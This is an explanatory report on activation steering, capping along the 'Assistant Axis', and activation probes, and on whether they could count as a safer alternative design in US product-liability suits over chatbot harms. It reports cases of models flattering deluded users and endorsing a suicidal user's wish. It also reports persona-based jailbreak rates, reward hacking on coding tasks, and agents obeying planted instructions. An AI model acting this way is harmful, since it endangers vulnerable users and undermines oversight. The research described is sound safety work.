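The researchers drew up 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations across the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

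They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default character was almost at the consultants' end. The roles' positions along this direction were very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The Assistant Axis is closely related to this direction but simpler to compute. It is the average activations of the default character minus the average of all the role vectors.

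Part of the axis exists before post-training turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers used it to steer two models that had only been pre-trained, the text shifted towards helpful human professions such as therapist and consultant. Post-training seems to pick out a character already present in human writing and, in the researchers' words, "only loosely tethers" the model to it.

To test how well three language models keep to their default character, the researchers had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed near their default character in coding and writing help. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users weren't trying to trick them. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users.

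The measurements suggest that "drift" happens more immediately than the word implies. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature pushed the model away from the default, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept it there. A long conversation still matters because the model's earlier replies shape what the user writes next.

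Models that had moved further from their default were more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the link was fairly loose. The researchers had the models take on a role in one turn and gave them a harmful request in the next. Distance from the default correlated with compliance at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. Models near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers.

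### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token, however the model is behaving at the time. Activation capping acts only when the activations leave a set range. At each chosen layer, the software applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the token's list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is a threshold. ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h on v, a single number for how far the activations lie in the assistant's direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives this number.

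If τ = 5 and the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 is −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times v adds 3 along the axis, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then 7 − 5 is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. With two numbers per token and v = (1, 0), the rule turns activations of (2, 6) into (5, 6) and leaves (7, 6) unchanged. The second number stays at 6 in both cases because it isn't part of the projection onto the axis.

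Despite its name, the rule sets a floor here, because low values on this axis are the worrying ones. For a harmful trait such as sycophancy, an engineer would replace min with max to set a ceiling.

Lu and colleagues had to apply the rule at several neighbouring layers (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80) to get a useful effect. They did not report capping results for Gemma. The best threshold was about the default character's average projection. With the floor at the average, capping must also alter many ordinary replies, so its effect on everyday performance matters.

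The test for harm used 1,100 persona-based attacks, which are prompts that try to get harmful answers out of a model by having it take on a different character. Without capping, the attacks succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. A 60 percent cut from a rate of 80 percent would still leave harmful responses to 32 percent of attacks.

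The researchers tested everyday performance with four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for maths and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Overall, performance did not suffer, and some settings raised scores slightly. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the best on these same tests, so another team starting from scratch might see somewhat weaker results.

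Llama's projection on the axis fell slowly from turn to turn in the conversation where it came to endorse a user's wish to leave the world behind. At first Llama said its primary goal was to provide assistance and answer questions. Later it wrote that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before", and by the end it told the user they were leaving behind "the pain, the suffering, and the heartache of the real world". With capping, it did not endorse the wish.

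Two conversations with Qwen went a similar way. In one, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from everyone, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the other, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of machine consciousness. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, Qwen pointed the first user towards other people and answered the second with suitable caution. The second conversation is closer to the Soelberg suits than the Llama one is, though this user's delusion was about an awakening machine rather than a mother's plot.

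The three conversations were hand-picked, and the user's side of each was scripted or simulated. The user's messages stayed the same in the capped versions, but a real person who got a better answer on the third turn might have written something different on the fourth. The researchers also checked their choice of cap on the case studies, so the case studies are not fully independent tests of it.

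A more basic limit of capping along the Assistant Axis is that it returns a model to its default character, so it cannot fix a fault in that default. Many of the suits over GPT-4o allege that the model flattered people by default. A remedy would have to target sycophancy itself, and the evidence for steering against sycophancy is weaker.

### Uneven effects

A steering vector that works on average can fail in a particular conversation. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved the average in the intended direction but shifted 29 to 43 percent of individual samples the opposite way. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the share was around half. The experiments measured how strongly a model favoured one answer over another, which is very different from a conversation with a distressed teenager. Still, a maker would want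 to know which users the vector might affect in the wrong direction before turning it on for everyone.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, reviews earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues on a Llama and a Qwen model. The vectors' effects were uneven partly because the models preferred certain answer words, such as "Yes" over "No". The effects also shrank when text instructions were added to the conversation. The vectors carried over best to new situations when the model already tended to behave as intended, which is a drawback in a safety device that has to work when the model is behaving badly.

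Results can also differ between models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights made it give in to users' pressure about a quarter less often. The same procedure had no effect on a model from another family, even though a probe could detect the direction about equally well there. Detecting a trait therefore does not guarantee being able to change it, and a plaintiff's expert who had tested steering on a downloadable model could not assume that it would work on ChatGPT.

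### Steering against prompting and further training

A maker that wants a less sycophantic chatbot can also ask for this in the system prompt or train the model further. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches with steering on two small Gemma models. The models had to work each of 500 concepts into their answers while doing what the user asked. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and its fluency. The researchers combined the scores so that failing on any one dragged down the total. Prompting scored highest, followed by further training. Steering with the difference between two averages, the method behind persona vectors, scored far lower. The best steering method, which learns its vector from examples, did much better but on average still scored below both prompting and further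 training.

This result is less damaging to the lawsuits than it looks, because the models in AxBench had to add a topic, while a chatbot maker would want to suppress a trait. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also point out that the comparison can seem unfair, because these models have been trained to follow instructions. They defended one of the losing methods, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. When they labelled the features more carefully, it performed almost as well as a standard form of further training, but prompting still did better.

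*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompting works better overall, but that steering can match or beat it when the target is coarse, and does worse relative to prompting as the target becomes more specific. "Be less of a flatterer" is a coarse target, while "Challenge this user's belief about his mother, gently, now" is a very specific one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tests steering that imitates the effect of a prompt and finds that it beats actual prompting on some models but not others.

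Two studies are closer to what a chatbot maker would need. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried to get Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to push back constructively when giving personal advice if the person's situation called for it.

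| Test | No intervention | Prompting | Steering | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: adding a concept (score from 0 to 2, higher is better) | – | 0.894 | 0.239 with a difference of averages; 0.543 with the best method | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Meek and colleagues: cheating on impossible tasks (lower is better) | 27% | 2% | 3% or less with capping; 0% with the best added vector | – |
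| Kumar and colleagues: pushing back when warranted (higher is better) | 16% | – | 20% against the sycophancy vector; 39% with a purpose-built vector | 54% with the best recipe |

The results on cheating are the best evidence that capping works outside the laboratory that invented it. Lu and colleagues had tested only models without reasoning training and called for tests on newer kinds. Qwen3.5-27B reasons at length before it acts, and the recorded sessions that Meek and colleagues used to find their vectors ran to as many as 120 turns. Capping barely changed the share of ordinary tasks the model solved. But a set of principles in the prompt did about as well and required no engineering.

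Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose their effect in very long sessions, and warn that hostile instructions could cancel most of the benefit. Earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite found a similar problem, with models becoming markedly less faithful to a persona set in the system prompt within a few turns.

The results on advice are more discouraging and directly relevant to the flattery claims. Subtracting the sycophancy vector hardly made the model more willing to challenge anyone. Kumar and colleagues observe that less sycophancy is not the same as more constructive challenge. A model can stop agreeing and become evasive or contemptuous. The vector built for constructive pushback did much better, but the researchers had made it partly from the replies of models they had already retrained, and it raised unwarranted pushback from 1 to 5 percent.

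The model failed even though its activations contained the relevant information. A probe that read the activations before the model replied identified 75 percent of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model gave one in only 5 percent. Training closed part of that gap. Kumar and colleagues call their steering results exploratory because some tests reused examples they had used to build the vectors.

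They also tried capping along the Assistant Axis on a version of the model they had trained to imitate advice from Reddit. The training had often made it cynical, and capping hardly changed its replies. The researchers did not verify that the cap had raised the projections, and the fault came from training, not from a long conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence about drift, but it suggests that capping is not a general cure for bad advice.

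A rival remedy for drift needs no access to the activations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, examined long sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding tools. The researchers copied the conversation at various points and asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. A fresh model would typically reply that it had no preferences, while the same model deep into a session might name Python and explain why. Using one representative session, they found a clear shift like this in 17 of 23 models from ten organisations, including leading commercial ones.

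They then inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected style of answer. This restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off during the test. Control experiments suggested that the interruption mattered more than its wording.

The drift that Ding and colleagues measured was mostly harmless, and a reminder that stops a model from saying it loves Python might not stop it from encouraging suicide. None of these studies compared the reminder with capping on the same emotional conversations, which is the test a court would want. If the reminder worked in those conversations, it would help families suing companies that only rent their models, because any such company could insert one.

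### Weakened refusals and lost abilities

Adding a steering vector for one behaviour can accidentally weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Models refuse these requests partly through directions in their activations, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that steering vectors for other behaviours partly overlap with the main refusal direction.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured how steering affected three small open models' resistance to attacks. They steered for traits such as self-awareness, which have no obvious connection with refusing harmful requests. In one Qwen model, the average share of attacks that drew a harmful answer rose from 9.0 to 26.8 percent. The researchers then removed the part of each steering vector that they found was causing the harm. The share fell to 7.5 percent,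 and the vectors kept most of their intended effect.

Li and Kasneci added fixed vectors and did not test capping. Steering towards the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis made models *less* likely to give harmful answers, so the danger depends on the vector. Before a maker that steered against flattery could call the new design safer, it would have to retest all its other safeguards and perhaps correct the vector, which would add to the design's cost.

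Stronger steering tends to reduce a model's general ability more. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger, whichever method the researchers used. Capping has done better so far, with no serious loss in the tests by Lu and colleagues or by Meek and colleagues, probably because it changes the activations less.

None of those tests measured fiction or role-play, where capping could do much more damage to the output. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from their default character, and Lu and colleagues accept that some of the other characters are harmless. Character.AI's whole product is role-play, though capping would not necessarily ruin it. In one experiment, a capped Qwen still played the shady information broker the user had asked for, while refusing the unethical requests or suggesting legal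 alternatives. But a cap strict enough to keep a Character from declaring its love to a 14-year-old might also make a *Game of Thrones* villain sound like the model's default character.

### Steering in public products

The best-known public use of steering was Golden Gate Claude, a playful demonstration in which Anthropic let people talk to a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet for about a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, and they turned that feature up far beyond its normal level. The model then brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject, and when users asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge.

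The demonstration showed that a company could serve a steered model to the public, but not that steering makes a chatbot safer. It also showed that steering a model strongly in one direction can degrade the rest of its behaviour.

It is unclear whether any maker steers activations in a regular commercial chatbot. Companies seldom publish details of how they run their models, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence that none do. As late as October 2026, Meek and colleagues presented their work as a step towards control over production systems. Monitoring is further along than steering, as makers already use probes in production to detect misuse such as cybercrime.

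## Activation monitoring: detecting danger from the inside

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so unlike steering, it doesn't risk making the chatbot's replies worse. It only produces a score, and the maker still has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm and what should happen then.

### How a probe works

Training a probe starts much like extracting a persona vector, with stored activations from two groups of conversations, here labelled dangerous and harmless. Engineers then fit a list of weights, w, and a single number, b, so that this formula gives results near 1 for dangerous text and near 0 for harmless text:

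score = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is a token's list of activations, w·x combines the two lists into one number, as the projection in activation capping does, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If a layer held only two numbers per token, with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −2, activations of (6, 2) would give 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, which σ converts to a score of 0.95. Activations of (2, 4) would give 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, for a score of 0.12. With the alarm set at 0.9, only the first token would trigger it. A real probe does this with thousands of numbers per token, and also needs a rule for combining the scores of all the tokens in a conversation, such as taking the average or the highest.

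Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot already computes x to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs well under a million arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

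The main alternative to activation monitoring is a separate model that reads the conversation as text and judges whether something is wrong. This costs more and can delay replies, but any company that has the text can do it, including one that rents the model behind its chatbot.

Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model's activations contain, in principle, no information about the user that the full text lacks, because the model computes them from that text. A probe uses the interpretation that the model has already done, so it needs little extra computation. A maker without probes therefore still had the same evidence of a user's distress, though it may have lacked an affordable way to check every message.

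### Probes against cyberattacks and weapons

The best-documented commercial use is at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because an attacker's request can look much like ordinary security work. The probes did not check the model's replies.

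Ordinary probes missed most attacks hidden in long inputs. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests buried in long stretches of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99 percent of these attacks, because a few high-scoring tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 88 percent. The researchers' preferred probe, which averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, missed only 3 percent. But it missed 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, a pattern much closer to the one in the chatbot lawsuits.

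The best probes performed about as well as a language model that read the prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind drew on these findings when it deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

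Anthropic's system is similar but guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while Claude is writing and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is a language model. Cunningham's team ran the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that had a language model check everything. Combining the probe and the language model worked so well because they tended to make different mistakes.

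A probe may not always need that help. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. The researchers set both to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe ran on an extra graphics processor and slowed Beam's output by 0.6 percent.

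All three systems are designed to detect people who want help with an attack or a weapon. They make it hard for a chatbot company to argue that running a probe on every conversation is impractical or too expensive. They provide very little evidence about whether a probe can recognise someone who is suicidal. A maker would need different training data and new tests for that.

### Probes for distress, delusion and dependence

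The most relevant test had discouraging results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which someone had a lot at stake. Across six test sets, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes example above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91 percent of the time (a measure called AUROC, on which guessing would score 50 percent). On the mental health set, however, the probes did worse than almost every language model that read the text, and the researchers could not explain why.

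McKenzie and colleagues also measured how many high-stakes cases each method caught when it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others. The best probe caught 43 percent and the best language model 55 percent. They concluded that probes could be a useful first filter but should not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tested probes for self-harm itself on four small open models, using a few hundred social-media posts from each of two collections. AUROC was between 92 and 97 percent on one collection but only 70 to 82 percent on the other, which contained more figurative language. On that second collection, the probes tended to miss people who wrote about self-harm in metaphors, and to wrongly flag mental health campaigners and people describing somebody else's crisis.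 They might well also flag a mother asking a chatbot how to help her suicidal son. The tests also used single posts, which are a poor substitute for a conversation that develops over weeks.

For delusions, even tests of what chatbots say are scarce. *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, notes that few tools exist for studying such spirals over many turns. The closest thing to an internal signal is the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues measured Qwen's position on this axis during a conversation in which it told a user that they were not losing touch with reality. They found that its position fell as the user kept rejecting its cautious answers, and then stayed low.

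An alarm based on that reading would have the advantage of monitoring the chatbot's condition without diagnosing the user. But it would go off during harmless role-play, and it might stay silent if the chatbot flattered a deluded user while remaining in its default character. A sycophancy probe would suit that case better. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that such probes work better on new datasets when they read a model's position along the main directions of a map of roles instead of its raw activations.

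We found no published test of a probe for emotional dependence. Dependence may be especially hard to detect this way because it shows in how often someone comes back to the chatbot and what they give up to do so, and the activations from one conversation may not reflect either.

### What makers already do

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

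The company's main remedy was further training. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated replies. The retrained model went into service on October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent.

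OpenAI wrote those standards and ran the tests, so the figures are weaker evidence than results from an outside trial. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, which suggests some of the remaining failures are matters of opinion.

Moving a conversation to a safer model requires detecting distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun this routing by September 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that some content had escaped its blocks, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. Google's Gemini shows users a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). A California State Assembly analysis explains that companion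 chatbot operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so some form of detection is now legally necessary for these chatbots in California.

A family that wants to rely on probes would therefore have to show what probes add to retraining, routing and text classifiers. The most likely answer is better detection of indirect signs of risk. When the company Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide, the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). But Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that probes fail on figurative language, which would weaken the family's argument.

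### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suicidal planning is rare among users, so even a good detector mostly flags people who are not planning suicide. OpenAI estimates that 150 of every 100,000 weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. A hypothetical detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,850 would find 135 people, miss 15 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 12 percent of its alarms would be correct.

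The first and third detectors in this table are hypothetical. The second has the same catch rate as the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested, though they tested it on a different task. The third adds a language model that confirms 90 percent of correct alarms and dismisses 95 percent of false ones.

| Detector | Correctly flagged, of 150 | Wrongly flagged, of 99,850 | Share of alarms that are correct |
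|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 135 | about 1,000 | 12% |
| Catches 43%, wrongly flags 1% | about 65 | about 1,000 | 6% |
| The first detector plus a second check | about 122 | about 50 | 71% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but misses about 13 more people who need help. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With that many users, the first detector would wrongly flag about 9 million people a week, and adding the second check would still leave about 450,000 wrongly flagged.

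The example also assumes that each person has one chance a week to set off the alarm. If the 1 percent applied to every conversation instead, someone with ten conversations a week would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. The monitor would then wrongly flag about 9,500 of 100,000 users. Gao gives the same warning about monitors for AI agents, where a 5 percent error rate leads to a 40 percent chance of at least one error in ten tries.

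Gao's experiments suggest that real detectors can perform much worse than their headline scores imply. One probe, meant to detect when an AI agent was about to obey malicious instructions planted in its data, had an AUROC of 92 percent. But at a setting meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other probes, set for 10 percent false alarms, produced 19 to 20 percent on new data. Gao treats the test as inconclusive because it had slightly fewer harmful cases than he had planned. In two other settings, probes clearly improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

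*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem with probes for harmful requests. An alarm threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of innocent prompts that sounded harmful. But the probes kept most of their ranking accuracy when the model received further training, so a maker might not have to build new probes for every update.

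An expert would therefore mislead a jury by calling a probe "92 percent accurate" based on its AUROC. The useful measure is how many users in danger the probe catches at a false-alarm rate the maker could accept, when tested on the maker's own conversations.

### After the alarm

How many false alarms a maker can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing a hotline number to 1,000 people who do not need it is a minor annoyance, but sending the police to their homes would be a disaster.

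Telling a model that a user may be suicidal can make its replies worse. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicide and self-harm, and had another language model check the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, adding labels that described the suicidal themes in the post increased the share of faulty replies in four of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. The models refused less often, but some then recommended irrelevant services or escalated inappropriately.

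Instructions written with clinicians worked far better. They told the model how to acknowledge what the person had said, check for immediate danger and bring in human support. With both the labels and the instructions, only 1.9 to 3.3 percent of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, and the instructions alone achieved most of the improvement. The instructions also work without access to activations. An alarm could still help decide when the model should follow the crisis instructions, which would be out of place in a conversation about homework.

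An alarm could also switch on steering, which would confine any side effects to the flagged conversations. But the choice of direction matters. Goel and colleagues removed the direction linked to refusals in two models to see whether they would engage safely with suicidal users. Outright refusals nearly disappeared, but the share of faulty replies rose in five of six comparisons. No one seems to have tested probe-triggered steering on conversations with people in distress.

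The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. Ending it is the easiest response to program, but Goel and colleagues point out that suicide-prevention guidance stresses staying engaged with the person, and that refusing to engage can be a safety failure. A jury might reasonably find that ChatGPT should have stopped discussing philosophers' deaths with the boy, without finding that it should have ended the conversation.

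Human review intrudes on privacy more than any other response that stays within the company. With the first invented detector, staff would read the private conversations of about 1,000 people who showed no signs of suicidal planning to find 135 who did. Calling the authorities is more intrusive still, but Altman has said that it may be reasonable when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a gentler option for adults, a feature that lets them name a trusted contact in advance.

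Even if no human reads the conversation, a probe for suicidal thoughts produces a guess about the user's mental health, which most users never agreed to. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation and surveillance easier. A company could use the same score to offer help to a lonely user or to keep that user talking longer. It could reduce the danger by showing help automatically within the conversation and then deleting the score, but it would have less evidence of how well the probe works, including evidence it might need to defend itself in court.

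## Is steering a feasible alternative design?

A family that relies on steering in court must present it as the safer design that the maker should have chosen. How much the family must prove depends on which state's law applies. That difference matters more for steering than for a saw brake, because a plaintiff's expert can buy a saw and test it, while hardly anyone outside OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's activations.

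### Who has to prove what

The best-known strict rule is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary. To show that a product is defective in design under this rule, the plaintiff must prove that the seller, or someone earlier in the chain of distribution, could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that leaving that design out "renders the product not reasonably safe" (quoted in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Pariente, 2015).

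The Institute's comment f lists factors for judging the alternative, such as the size and likelihood of the foreseeable risks, the product's warnings, and consumers' expectations, including those created by the maker's marketing. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that, under comment g, consumer expectations are no longer a separate test of defect. A drafters' note to comment f, reproduced in the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Design Defect* (1999), adds that the alternative must make the product safer overall. If it does not, the fact that it would have prevented this particular injury "is of no moment". Under comment e, the plaintiff need not show an alternative if the design is manifestly unreasonable.

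Florida's Supreme Court rejected this rule in 2015. William Aubin had breathed in dust from products containing Union Carbide's asbestos while supervising building work in the early 1970s, and was diagnosed with a fatal cancer in 2008. An appeals court threw out his $6.6 million judgment, partly because the trial judge had not applied the Restatement, but the Supreme Court reinstated the judgment. In Florida, a plaintiff may show that a safer design existed but does not have to, and the maker may show that none existed.

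Pariente took several of her reasons from other states' courts. Wisconsin's court had objected that section 2(b) demands more of an injured person than negligence law does. Pennsylvania's court had warned that the section could exempt novel products from liability when no alternative design exists. That warning applies to chatbots, because such an exemption would give a maker more protection when less is known about how to make its product safe.

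Florida's standard jury instructions include both the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) describes a later appeal, about a complex medical device, in which the court allowed an instruction on the risk-utility test alone. A judge in the Florida State University suits might likewise give only the risk-utility instruction for a language model.

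California law favors the plaintiff more. *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978) concerned a worker hit by falling lumber after he jumped clear of a high-lift loader. It set out the state's two tests for a design defect, one of which weighs risks against benefits. Under that test, the plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider the same five factors as in the Massachusetts table saw case. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the maker loses. Tobriner reasoned that the cost and feasibility of alternatives are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer", which is even truer of a commercial language model than of a loader.

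A California plaintiff usually offers an alternative design anyway, because jurors find it easier to call a design bad when they see a better one. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (Baxter, 1994), the plaintiff's ankles broke when a wheel of her Camaro collapsed in a collision, and her experts pointed to the Ford Mustang's frame as a safer layout. General Motors answered that the Mustang's layout did not suit the Camaro's design goals and was not distinctly safer in every kind of collision.

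The consumer expectations test would let a family avoid this argument, but relying on it alone is risky. Mallory Harcourt's two-year-old son climbed into her Tesla Model X, put it into drive and pinned her against a wall. She gave up the risk-benefit test before trial and argued only that ordinary buyers do not expect a toddler to be able to drive off in a car. She lost in the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), without a jury deciding her claim. The court reviewed the cases in which the consumer expectations test applies, from a missing grab bar on a bus to a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, and found hers unlike any of them.

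A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself could fairly be called an extreme failure, like the exploding car. A claim that the model's character moved too far along an axis in its activations would need the risk-benefit test, because it doesn't allege that kind of failure. After *Harcourt*, a careful lawyer would plead both claims.

The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The alternative must, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using scientific knowledge that existed or was reasonably achievable. The same requirements apply to a negligence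 claim over a defective product, because the statute counts it as a product liability action.

| Rule | What the plaintiff must prove | What the maker must or may prove |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design existed, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | May dispute either point |
| California, risk-benefit test | The design caused the injury | Must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers |
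| California, consumer expectations test | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the injury | May not defend the design with expert evidence on its risks and benefits |
| Florida | A defect under either test, and causation; an alternative design is optional | May show that no reasonable alternative existed |
| Texas | A safer and feasible alternative that keeps the product useful, and causation | May dispute any of these points |

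Lawyers disagree about which rule is the most common. The Restatement's drafters said that "very substantial authority" supported their approach. Pariente replies that they counted Florida as a supporter because of a negligence case, and cites a 1996 survey in which only eight states required an alternative design, three through court decisions and five by statute. Sharkey agrees that few courts have adopted the strict requirement, but notes that most use some form of the risk-utility test.

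### The plaintiff's argument, premise by premise

Under the Texas statute or the Restatement, a plaintiff who relied on steering would have to establish five things:

1. The method exists.
2. It works on the kind of model that was involved in the injury.
3. Its cost is acceptable.
4. The chatbot would still be useful.
5. The change would not create an equal danger elsewhere.

In California the same five points would come up, but the maker would have to win the overall balance.

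**The method exists.** Lu and colleagues published the one-line rule for capping, and Anthropic had already let the public use a steered model, Golden Gate Claude. Courts have not insisted on a finished rival product, which matters because a maker will object that a laboratory result is not a product design and that Golden Gate Claude was a novelty that lasted about a day. Osorio won his case with a saw brake that no major manufacturer had adopted, and Texas accepts knowledge that was only "reasonably achievable". It also should not matter that steering is code instead of a metal part. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, find that courts dealing with software now consider whether a particular feature operates like a traditional component or safety mechanism. Capping operates like one because it has a threshold and acts only when the model crosses it. Whether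 the method existed early enough for a given death is a separate question.

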